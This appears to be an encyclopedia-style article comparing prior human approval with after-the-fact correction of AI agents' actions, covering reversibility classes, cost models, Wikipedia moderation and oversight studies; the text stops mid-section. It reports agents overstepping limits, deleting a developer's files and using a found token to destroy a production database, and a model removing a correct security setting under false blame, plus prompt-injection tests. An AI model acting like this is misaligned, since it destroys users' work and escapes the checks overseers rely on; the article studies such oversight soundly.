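# Correcting the actions of fast AI systems afterwards instead of approving them beforehand

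## Approving an action beforehand and correcting it afterwards

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, changing records or moving money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Researchers have not settled on one definition, but this one is close to the wording in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models. Each action an agent takes through a tool is called a tool call, and most studies of agents measure activity in tool calls.

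One way to guard against an agent's mistakes is prior approval, in which a person consents to a specific action before it takes effect. Another is after-the-fact correction, in which someone finds a wrong action after it has taken effect and fixes it or compensates for it. Older institutions often rely on correction. Exchanges cancel erroneous trades, banks reverse payments, and software teams roll back faulty releases, often when nobody approved the original action. Agents make the choice between the two harder to avoid because they can act faster than people can read. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, people were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

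### One mistake, handled both ways

Suppose a company has its agent delete duplicate entries from the customer database, and the agent picks the wrong one of two customers called Larsen. If deletions need prior approval, an employee compares the two records and refuses the request, and the customer never knows. But the employee also has to make the same comparison for every other deletion on the list, and nearly all of those are correct. If the employee's attention has slipped by the fortieth, they may approve the mistaken deletion too.

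Under correction the deletion takes effect at once. Two days later a colleague in billing looks for the record, finds it gone and asks for it back. According to Salesforce's *Restoring Deleted Records*, part of the documentation for the company's customer-record software, a deleted record stays in a Recycle Bin for 15 days, during which an undelete operation restores it. After that it is gone for good. So two days is early enough and sixteen would be too late. (Had the agent merged the two Larsens, undeleting would bring back the lost record, but the entries that the merge had moved over to the surviving customer would stay there.)

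In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called the two methods "pre-facto" and "post-facto" validation, and argued that checking afterwards is in many cases easier, because seeing what code did is often simpler than reading it and working out what it will do. The Larsen case partly supports this. The employee learns little from a record number on an approval screen, while the colleague in billing knows at once that a customer is missing. But in the paper's running example, an assistant asked to write to the user's boss sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, and after a short while nobody can unsend it. For such cases, the paper proposes damage confinement, which caps the harm an agent can do by limiting access or amounts. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it.

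### Restoration, compensation and irreversible actions

Getting the Larsen record out of the bin is restoration, which returns the affected thing to its earlier state. (When a whole computer system returns to a saved earlier state, engineers call this a rollback.) Compensation is a further action, such as a refund, that offsets the wrong one without bringing back the earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines this distinction formally, using ideas from database theory. An action is reversible if it has an exact inverse, so that performing the action and then the inverse leaves the world as it was, as when someone creates a file and then deletes it. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some follow-up leads to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a booking and pays the fee.

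An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects or acceptably compensate for them with the means available. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

Researchers disagree about what "acceptably" covers, for example when an agent has sent an email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five levels by how recoverable a mistake is. It puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders on the irreversible level, even if someone can still delete the stored message. The disagreement is partly about which kind of email is meant, since a second message can correct a wrong meeting time but can't undo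 the leak of a salary list.

The phrase "with the means available" also matters, because it makes irreversibility depend on the system around the agent as well as on the action. For example, a deletion can be undone only if the system keeps deleted items in a bin.

The recovery window is the time during which restoration or compensation is still possible, which was 15 days for the Larsen record. The detection delay is the time between the wrong action and its discovery, which was two days in that case. Correction can work only if the delay is shorter than the window and leaves enough time to carry out the repair. In trading and payments, the window ends at finality, the point after which the system's rules no longer let anyone revoke the trade or payment.

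### What correction needs

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. In practice, correction also requires that someone find the mistake within the recovery window and that the repair not be too burdensome.

The record needed to undo a mistake has to be stored where the mistake cannot damage it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that deleted some 48,000 working files in under two minutes. The developer had Git, a program that stores the history of a project's files, but the same deletion destroyed Git's stored copies. Git could still list thousands of filenames but not recover their contents. The account rests on a Reddit post that is no longer up, so its details deserve some caution.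 Patil and colleagues note that keeping several versions of a system's state also takes memory and computing, and they suggest saving checkpoints for groups of actions instead of making every action undoable.

A record is of little use to someone who isn't allowed to restore data from it. The hosting company Railway learned this when a customer's agent deleted a live production database. According to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the customer's machine and sent the delete command directly to Railway's API, the interface for programs. A person who deleted the same data through the web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Deletion through the API was immediate and the customer could not undo it. It also made the backups appear unavailable to the customer. Railway recovered the data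 itself and then gave API deletions the same 48-hour window, which let customers undo them without any change to the agent.

Outsiders are a harder obstacle, because reversing an action does not reverse what people have done in the meantime. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences as well as by the command, since reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. If an automatic notice told Larsen that the account was closed, and Larsen has since signed with a competitor, undeleting the record repairs only the database. Compensation, such as an apology or a discount, may still be possible, so an outsider's reliance on an action is a greater barrier to restoration than to correction.

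Someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected, but an agent's own errors seldom raise an alarm, as Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) point out in *SecondChance*. When an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, for example, the system returns a success message. Their benchmark restarts agents just after a mistake to test which of them recover. For 30 recorded attempts at tasks, they also checked, state by state, how long a repair remained possible. In nine attempts they could establish exactly when repair became impossible, and in all nine the wrong action itself made it impossible, so faster detection would not have helped. Fourteen other errors were still fixable at the end of the attempt.

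The last condition is the cost of compensation. Zhai and colleagues class an action as irreversible when compensation exists but is prohibitively expensive. Correcting an action may also harm other people. If a colleague has kept working in a file since the agent edited it, restoring the saved copy erases the colleague's work along with the mistake. This is one of the reasons Waghmare and Sufi give for thinking that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

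### What each method costs

A short calculation, devised for this reference, illustrates how these conditions trade off against the burden of review. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to data.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simpler rule for software that reads figures off documents. Human review has the lower expected loss only if the chance of an error is greater than the error rate that remains after review plus the ratio of the review cost to the loss from an error. Under this rule, an accepted error always causes its full loss. The comparison below adds the possibility of recovering some of that loss.

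| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | chance that an action is wrong | 0.01 |
| *H* | harm if a wrong action stands | varies |
| *r* | cost of reviewing one action beforehand, waiting included | $0.50 |
| *c* | share of wrong actions that review catches | 0.9 |
| *m* | cost per action of monitoring and of keeping undo available | $0.05 |
| *d* | share of wrong actions found in time | 0.9 |
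| *s* | share of the harm that recovery removes | 0.95 |
| *k* | cost of one recovery | $5 |

With approval, every action bears the cost of review, and the wrong actions that slip past the reviewer do their full harm. The expected cost per action is

*r* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H*.

With correction, every action bears the smaller cost of monitoring. Each wrong action does its harm, but for those found in time the owner gets back *sH* and pays *k* for the recovery:

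*m* + *p*[*H* − *d*(*sH* − *k*)].

Subtracting the second from the first, correction is the cheaper method when

*r* − *m* + *p*[(*ds* − *c*)*H* − *dk*] > 0.

With the values in the table, if a mistake does $200 of harm, the expected cost per action is 70 cents under approval and 38.5 cents under correction. At $900 of harm, both methods cost $1.40, and above that approval is cheaper. If nothing is recoverable (*d* = 0), approval is cheaper once the harm exceeds $50, so the recovery assumed in the table raises the threshold by a factor of 18.

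For costly mistakes, the comparison depends almost entirely on *ds* − *c*, because the fixed amounts become negligible. This term is the share of harm that correction recovers (0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855) minus the share that review prevents (0.9). The two shares are close, so modest changes to the assumptions change the $900 figure a lot. The table may well overstate how much reviewers catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If *c* is 0.136, correction is cheaper at every level of harm.

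The 0.9 for mistakes found in time is just as generous if the agent has to find and repair them on its own. The best of the 12 models that Dokme and colleagues tested corrected 21% of the errors without help. It made a full recovery, which also required finishing the task and meeting other conditions, in only 16% of cases. A written repair plan raised full recoveries to 27%. With *d* at 0.21 and everything else as in the table, approval becomes cheaper at about $63 of harm, not far above the figure for no recovery at all. The benchmark uses selected errors, some of them provably unfixable, so the 21% doesn't estimate how often agents correct their mistakes in real work. It is still a reason to have someone or something other than the agent that made a mistake find and repair it.

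The model also uses only average cost, which is misleading when a single error could be ruinous. Suppose a $2 million loss would bankrupt a company, an action goes wrong once in ten million times, and there is no means of recovery. With the other values as before, letting the actions run unreviewed is 27 cents cheaper per action on average. Over a million actions, however, the company has nearly a 10% chance of bankruptcy without review and about a 1% chance with it, so most owners would pay for the review.

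The formula also wrongly assumes that mistakes arrive one at a time. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback comes late, further work may already rest on the error, so a long detection delay both raises *H* and lowers *s*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual cost model, not estimated from data, in which the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If that harm did not grow, the lowest-cost policy would be to review every action when its expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. Because it does grow, reviewing only some actions can be best, and in the worked example for a low-stakes agent the best share is about a fifth.

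An owner can also use approval and correction together. If recovery works as well on the mistakes a reviewer misses as on any others, the combined cost is *r* + *m* + *p*(1 − *c*)[*H* − *d*(*sH* − *k*)]. At $900 of harm, this is about 69 cents per action, half the cost of either method alone. The combination is the cheapest of the three options once the harm reaches roughly $350. Real proposals also mix the methods, but usually according to the type of action. *Parallax* (2026), a design for running agents safely, checks actions before they run, saves the earlier state before destructive ones, and calls for human approval where an irreversible action reaches an outside system. Anthropic now has software approve most of its coding agent's tool calls, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

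The field is divided among three positions on whether approval or correction should be the rule. The first is to let agents act and then undo their mistakes, while confining the damage from any that can't be undone. The second is to require a person's approval only for irreversible actions and let the rest run. The third is to test every action before it takes effect, using software that can block it without waiting for a person.

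## The case for acting first and undoing mistakes

For AI agents, this position goes back to Patil and colleagues, who in 2024 released GoEx, an open-source program that carries out a language model's actions and tries to keep them reversible. A person still judges the agent's work, but only after seeing the result. Patil and colleagues compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably a better test than checking the recipe.

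Patil and colleagues argue that code is hard to read and that many requests are vague. A user who asks an agent to tidy a project folder may not learn how the agent interpreted the request until they see the result. Running the agent in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, doesn't solve this, because a command can leave the rest of the machine unharmed and still not do what the user wanted. But the paper reports no experiment in which people judged the same actions both before and after they were carried out, and Patil and colleagues call their own advocacy "somewhat philosophical". They also acknowledge that, for an audit report, checking how the auditor reached the conclusions may be better than judging the finished document.

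### How GoEx undoes actions

GoEx works with online services, databases and files. In each case, either the language model writes the undo command or GoEx uses one that people have already built and tested.

Suppose a user tells the agent to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. GoEx keeps a table of commands and their opposites, and if the table has no entry for this one, it prompts the model to write a reversal. It then records whether the reversal worked, so the model should be wrong about any command at most once. Patil and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee a correct reversal. Even the obvious pairing of "send" with "delete" can fail, because a delete command may also require the number of messages to remove. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the commands in it.

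For databases, the user can instead choose a transaction, a set of changes that stays provisional until someone commits it, which makes it permanent, or rolls it back, which discards all of it. The rollback is guaranteed to work, but a transaction slows the system down and other users may have to wait for it to end. Reversals written by the model avoid this wait. GoEx tests a reversal by running the action and then the reversal on a small mock database in a container. But the model also writes the mock database, so a single misunderstanding could spoil both the reversal and its test.

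A commit point also lets a user check many actions at once. If an agent renames 300 invoices, the user can look through the finished folder and then keep or discard the whole batch. Users can require a task to be all-or-nothing, so that the system returns to where it started if any step fails. This is useful when, for example, an agent has cancelled one meeting room and then can't book another. It doesn't undo a task that the agent completes wrongly, because no step has failed.

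Commit points also make approval and correction harder to tell apart. Until the user commits a transaction, other users of the database normally can't see the changes, so a person who inspects them is approving a finished draft. Patil and colleagues suggest a similar "dry run" for online services, which previews the result before anything changes. In both cases the person judges a result, as the position recommends, before a mistake has done any harm. But the work has to wait for that person, which is the main drawback of prior approval.

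### The email to the wrong person

GoEx cannot take back the sensitive email that the assistant sent to the wrong person instead of the boss. If the assistant had deleted an email, GoEx could have restored it from a local copy saved beforehand. For a sent message, it relies on damage confinement.

GoEx does this by controlling credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let a program into a user's accounts. It stores them on the user's device, searches each request for the name of a service, and releases only the credentials the request seems to need. A request to send a Slack message therefore gives access to Slack but not to the user's bank. Patil and colleagues regard such limits as expressing how much risk the user will accept. Someone might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but still not want an agent to have access to their bank account.

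This check would not have stopped the email. The user did ask for an email, so GoEx would have unlocked the email account without checking the recipient. Removing permission to send email would have prevented the leak, but it would also have blocked the message to the boss. A list of permitted recipients would be a better limit, as long as the wrong person was not on it.

Later designs have kept undo but rely on it less. In *Parallax*, the saved earlier state is only a fallback for harmful actions that get past the automatic check. The design assumes that an attacker may have taken over the language model, so it saves earlier states in a process that the model cannot alter. Patil and colleagues also treat the model as untrusted, yet GoEx relies on it to write many of the reversals. Railway's 48-hour window for deletions avoids that weakness because the hosting company supplies the undo.

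Some products also use damage confinement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, built into the company's coding agent, that isolates the agent's tools to keep them from doing dangerous things. Anthropic calls the sandbox safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

### Decisions that a company can walk back

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had already made a similar argument about human decisions in his letter to shareholders for 2015. He called decisions that a company cannot reverse "one-way doors", and said it should make them slowly and consult widely. Most decisions, he wrote, are "two-way doors", which can be reversed, so individuals or small groups with good judgment should make them quickly. He complained that large organisations tend to use the slow process for both, which makes them slow,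 needlessly averse to risk and less inventive.

The letter offers no data for its claim that most decisions are reversible, and its argument applies only partly to AI agents. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its models' tool calls are irreversible is consistent with the claim. But Bezos wanted quick decisions from people with good judgment, who would presumably notice a bad outcome and reverse course. An agent may not notice, and it may make several more decisions before anyone checks the first. Bezos also added in a footnote that companies that habitually use the quick method for irreversible decisions die out before they get large. His advice therefore works only if someone can tell whether a decision is reversible before it is made.

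### When Wikipedias reviewed edits first

Wikipedia is probably the best-known institution that relies on correcting mistakes afterwards. Almost anyone can change an article, the change appears at once, and any editor can restore an earlier version. Some language editions, however, have tried prior approval through a system called FlaggedRevs. It holds edits by newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer accepts them, and readers see the last accepted version in the meantime. Trusted editors still publish immediately. In the German edition, the software grants trusted status after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

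In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 editions that adopted the system. They compared the twelve months before each edition switched it on with the twelve months after, allowing for the trend each edition was already following. They used reverts, where one editor undoes another's edit, as a sign of poor quality. The table gives the average change at the moment of switching on, in standard deviations, which measure how much a figure usually varies within an edition.

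| Outcome | Editors without accounts | First-time registered editors | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All reverted edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits reverted | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| Edits made | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The large changes are all in the first row. That is partly a matter of design, since readers can't see an edit that is still in the queue. But if reviewers had approved bad edits that others later undid, those would have counted as visible, so the fall also suggests that reviewers caught most of what the community would have rejected anyway. (The measure misses any bad edit that a reviewer accepted and nobody ever undid.)

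Knowing that someone would check their work did not make writers more careful, as the share of reverted edits hardly changed. The feared side effects were also small. Among nearly two million new editors, the chance of coming back fell only slightly. For newcomers with an account whose first edits were not published, it fell by about 2% from 67%. Established editors showed no clear decline, though reviewing might have left them less time to write.

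There is some evidence that people without accounts edited less. Tran and colleagues report that this result is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, but the p-value they print, 0.003, is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would have missed many smaller effects.

In the most careful of these comparisons, prior approval did what its supporters hoped and reduced participation only modestly. Anyone who argues for acting first has to explain why agents are different, and the best explanation is probably waiting time. On German Wikipedia, with almost 20,000 reviewers, the median delay for edits by people without accounts was two hours. On Russian Wikipedia, with about 2,400, it was more than 13 days. The study did not measure what readers lost while good edits waited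 for approval. A volunteer who has corrected a date can easily wait two hours, but an agent may have a dozen further steps that depend on the first. Waiting doesn't discourage agents, though, so the discouragement that Wikipedians worried about is no reason to exempt agents from review.

Only 24 editions of Wikipedia adopted FlaggedRevs, which is odd if it worked. Tran, Take and colleagues (2024) studied archived discussions and seven interviews to find out why. In *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, they found that the system clashed with the communities' social norms. According to a review in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper about Wikipedia, the study also identified other obstacles, including unclear instructions for moderators and a lack of technical support. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, stopped new deployments in 2017 because of technical problems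 and staffing costs. Wikipedia's preference for correction is therefore weak evidence that correction gives better results.

### How fast Wikipedia corrects itself

Correction on Wikipedia is nonetheless fast. Cobb (2009), in *Study of vandalism survival times*, found that half of all vandalism on the English edition disappeared within four minutes. The median doesn't show how long the slower half lasted, and Tran and colleagues point out that hoaxes and disinformation often go undetected for long periods.

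Much of the speed comes from software. ClueBot NG, a program that detects and undoes vandalism on English Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated the breakdowns as natural experiments. While the bot was down, bad edits took almost twice as long to undo, and a smaller share of edits got undone. Other editors and tools eventually undid the remaining bad edits.

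Nobody switched the bot off in response to a change in vandalism, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of different sites. It partly supports correction, because the system kept working after losing one of its main parts. But it also suggests that people alone correct slowly, even on a site with thousands of volunteers. A company that relies on correcting its agents would probably need software as well as people to look for their mistakes. The study measured how long bad edits lasted, but not how many people read and believed them in the meantime.

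### Change approval in software teams

Software releases are a closer comparison to what most agents do. Many software companies require a change advisory board, usually a committee from outside the team, to approve changes to a live system before release. Using surveys of software teams by the research programme DORA, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) reported in *Accelerate* that teams under external approval took longer to get changes into use, released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. They found no correlation between external approval and the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure, and concluded that external approval is worse than having no approval process.

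*Management Practices for Software*, a reader's notes on the book, describes a comparison of four approval arrangements. Teams that relied on peer review or had no approval process performed better, and teams that needed outside approval for every change performed worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not significantly correlated with performance. The data come from surveys made between 2014 and 2017, according to *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a post by Octopus Deploy, which sells release software.

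DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains how approval could do harm. Heavier approval slows each change, so teams put more changes into each release. A bigger release is harder to check, and when it fails, it is harder to tell which change to undo. If the company responds to the failure by requiring more approvals, the next release will be even bigger.

Even so, these are correlations in what people reported about their own workplaces. DORA says that organisations often add approvals when their systems are unstable. If boards mostly oversee systems that were already prone to failure, an average fail rate could mean the boards prevent quite a few failures. The fail rate also doesn't measure severity, so a board that stopped only rare disasters would hardly change it.

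Some evidence suggests that boards seldom reject changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a review in which the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, examined about a million changes. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. The boards may have approved changes without much scrutiny, or teams may have submitted only changes they had already tested well because they knew a board would review them.

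*Accelerate* also recommends peer review within the team, combined with an automatic process that detects and rejects bad changes. The peer review, at least, can happen before a change reaches users, so the book gives little support to releasing changes first and checking them later. Its evidence is mainly against approval by outsiders who don't know the work well. An employee who approves an agent's commands without having followed the task is in much the same position as those outsiders.

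### From approving to interrupting

Some evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, as they gain experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops).

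Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action first and so rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises against rules that require people to approve every action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks it matters more that someone is in a position to intervene.

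However, interrupting an agent only stops it, and someone still has to reverse any mistakes it has already made. Many interruptions also aren't responses to mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone. The study did not measure how many errors each group of users missed, so we can't conclude from it which way of supervising works better.

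The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures on auto-approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had presumably used it less. The product's settings may also explain some of the change, because Claude Code at the time asked users to approve every action unless they turned this off. Some may have turned it off because they were tired of clicking "approve", a fatigue that Anthropic describes.

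Data from Anthropic's own staff are slightly more encouraging. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention evidently did not prevent better results. But Anthropic released better models during those months, and it used Claude to judge whether tasks had succeeded.

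Anthropic also warns that software may be a special case. People can run a program, test it and compare it with the previous version before releasing it. In medicine, law or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. This is also a problem for GoEx's central claim that a result is easier to judge than a plan, which holds only when the person can recognise a good result. Someone with no legal training can read a finished contract in full and still miss a clause that will cost them money.

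### When the record belongs to someone else

Wikipedia and software teams also own the systems they correct. Wikipedia stores every version of an article, and editors can restore one without asking an outside company. A software team can likewise reinstall its previous release. Patil and colleagues expect undo to work in files and databases to which the program has full access, but to be limited in services such as Gmail, where the program lacks that access.

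Even Wikipedia can correct only its own copy of an article. flyingpenguin's *Wikipedia Vandalism on “Black Tom” Entry* (2022) describes an attack on the article about an explosion in 1916. Someone without an account added hateful text at 00:13 on 20 February 2022, and by 00:19 the article had been restored. That would count as a quick success in a study of how long vandalism lasts, but on 4 March the search engines DuckDuckGo and Qwant were still showing the vandalised version. If the article had been under FlaggedRevs, the text would probably never have reached the public page for search engines to copy.

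Agents often change records that their users don't control. If an agent orders the wrong parts from a supplier or files an incorrect form with a government office, the user may have to ask that organisation to fix the mistake. Restoring a Wikipedia article usually takes less effort than vandalising it, which helps volunteers keep up. Correcting an agent's mistakes may take more effort than making them, because the agent can make hundreds of changes in minutes and a person then has to work out which were wrong. Rolling back the whole batch is quick, but it also removes the good changes.

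When an action can't be undone, GoEx has to rely on access limits, which someone must set before the agent acts. Setting them is a kind of prior approval, given once for a whole class of actions. It spares the user from reading every command, but it can't separate good actions from bad ones of the same kind. In the email example, the user can either forbid the assistant to send email or accept that it will sometimes write to the wrong person. The assistant could instead prepare a draft and let the user check the recipient before clicking "Send", but that is prior approval of a single action.

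## The case for requiring approval only for irreversible actions

Under the middle position, an agent needs a person's approval only when nobody could undo a mistake. An assistant could sort and file a user's inbox freely but would have to ask before sending an email. The rule applies Bezos's distinction between reversible decisions ("two-way doors") and irreversible ones ("one-way doors") to an agent's individual actions.

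### The value of waiting

The economic argument for the rule comes from conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether a society should build on wild land when it doesn't yet know how much people will value the land later. If it waits, it can still build later, but once it builds, it can't get the wilderness back. So when the society expects to learn more, waiting is worth more than a plain comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. Henry made a similar argument in the same year. Economists call the extra amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the act is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

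Suppose an agent is about to take an action that gains $10 with probability 0.9 and loses $50 with probability 0.1. Its owner will learn tomorrow which it is, and waiting until then costs $1. If the action is irreversible, the two choices are worth

acting now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $4

waiting: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = $8.

Acting now makes money on average, so an owner who checked only for that would go ahead. Waiting is still worth twice as much, because it avoids the $50 loss. (This doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the figures are plain averages.)

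Now suppose the owner can undo the action tomorrow for $2, and a mistake does no other harm in the meantime. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = $8.80, which is more than waiting is worth, because the owner pays for the undo in only one case in ten but pays $1 for waiting every time. Acting first is better unless the cost of undoing a mistake, plus any harm it does before tomorrow, exceeds $10.

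This example assumes that the owner will learn the truth just by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's original result also assumes that information comes with time, whether or not anyone builds. An agent's owner usually has to get the information from a reviewer, who may not have it. If the reviewer approves every good action and catches a share *c* of the bad ones, asking is worth 3 + 5*c* dollars, so it beats acting at once only if the reviewer catches more than a fifth of the bad actions. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test, asking would be worth $3.68, slightly less than letting the irreversible action run. Patil and colleagues think that mistakes often show only in the result, in which case the owner may learn nothing by waiting.

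### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turn the principle into rules that software can apply. They classify each action by its least recoverable effect and attach a policy to each class.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, which the user has the authority to do and no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
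| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, passwords, availability and physical objects | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible, as with disclosed information or data destroyed for good | Never act alone |

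A person can still authorise an R4 action. By default, the software that Waghmare and Sufi released requests approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions alike, and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent program's existing permission rules. It therefore requests approval for many actions that someone could correct afterwards, such as a booking that the user could cancel for a known fee.

A call's class depends on its details as well as on the tool. Each tool starts in the class of the worst thing it can do, and rules can lower the class for narrowly described uses. For example, a rule for a database tool shouldn't lower the class merely because a command begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, since such a command can also trigger functions that change data. By contrast, Zhai and colleagues give each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 that depends on the tools provided for it, so the ratio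 is known before the agent starts. That makes planning easier, but it is hard to reconcile with an ordinary tool like a browser, where closing a tab loses a draft in some editors and not in others.

The software can also take account of what the agent did earlier. Once an agent has read any data in a session, a "session guard" treats every later action that could send data out as R4, unless all its destinations are on an approved list.

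### AWS's three tiers

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends a simpler three-tier scheme to its customers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run automatically, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's explicit approval first.

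These tiers depend on impact as well as reversibility, so a reversible action may still need approval if it could do serious damage before anyone undoes it. A hospital could restore two patient records that an agent had swapped, but a doctor might already have used the wrong record to treat someone. Waghmare and Sufi likewise say their classes can't replace a judgement of severity.

AWS's advice is not entirely consistent. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, but the baseline it suggests lets only read-only actions run without approval and requires one reviewer to approve even low-risk changes. A minor, reversible edit to a record would run without approval under the three tiers but need a reviewer's approval under the baseline.

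A reviewer can reduce the waiting by approving a pattern of actions once, so that later actions matching it need no new approval. AWS advises limiting each such approval to a specific command, resource or form of request, and never approving a whole type of operation without limits. This resembles the budget that Waghmare and Sufi allow for R2 actions, since in both cases the person decides before knowing exactly what the agent will do.

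AWS also wants a time limit on every approval request, so that an agent doesn't stall when nobody answers. When time runs out, the request goes to a second reviewer or triggers a safe fallback, which is typically to block the action. But blocking is safe only if waiting does no lasting harm. If an agent asks permission to cut off an intruder and nobody replies for an hour, the data may be gone. In that case, avoiding irreversible losses is a reason to act without approval.

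### How often the agent would have to ask

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions is meant to save people from approving harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by applying several rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Of these, 1,112 came from tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The other 1,046 came from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in material they read.

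Attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The table shows how many of those 29 actions each rule would have held for approval, and how often it would have interrupted the 1,209 runs without an attack. The read/write rule, the simplest alternative, lets an agent read freely but requires approval before the agent changes anything.

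| Rule | Attack actions held, of 29 | Requests in harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Session guard, web visits counted as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The session guard did not reduce the approval burden. It produced nine more requests than the read/write rule, and about 85% of the successful harmless runs would still have met at least one request. The guard sorts actions into five classes, but in the customer-service runs, which accounted for 1,819 of its requests, it produced the same number as the read/write rule, which requires approval for every change. Apparently almost none of the changes those agents made counted as restorable. The high-severity rule cut requests by 43% but missed 20 of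 the 29 attacks.

The guard holds 11 more attacks than the read/write rule because of how it treats web visits. The address an agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site, so the guard treats a visit as a possible disclosure once the agent has read something. All 11 attacks took place in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. If web visits count as ordinary reading, the guard holds 18 attacks, the same number as the read/write rule.

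A replay of an agent's past actions can show where a rule would have required approval, but not whether a person would have refused it or what the agent would have done next.

### When someone wrongly blames the agent

There is better evidence that an approval gate can prevent damage. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested what agents do when someone falsely blames their correct work for a problem. In one of the 365 tasks, a website's security certificate is set correctly, but an infrastructure lead blames that setting for a fault and asks the agent to fix the problem. The facts needed to check this claim are on another company's system, so the agent should leave the setting alone and ask for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

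Mao and colleagues measured the damage by running a fixed set of ordinary events after the agent had finished, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website. The harm in a run is the percentage of those events that fail. They report the mean harm across runs and the over-correction rate, the share of runs in which at least one event failed.

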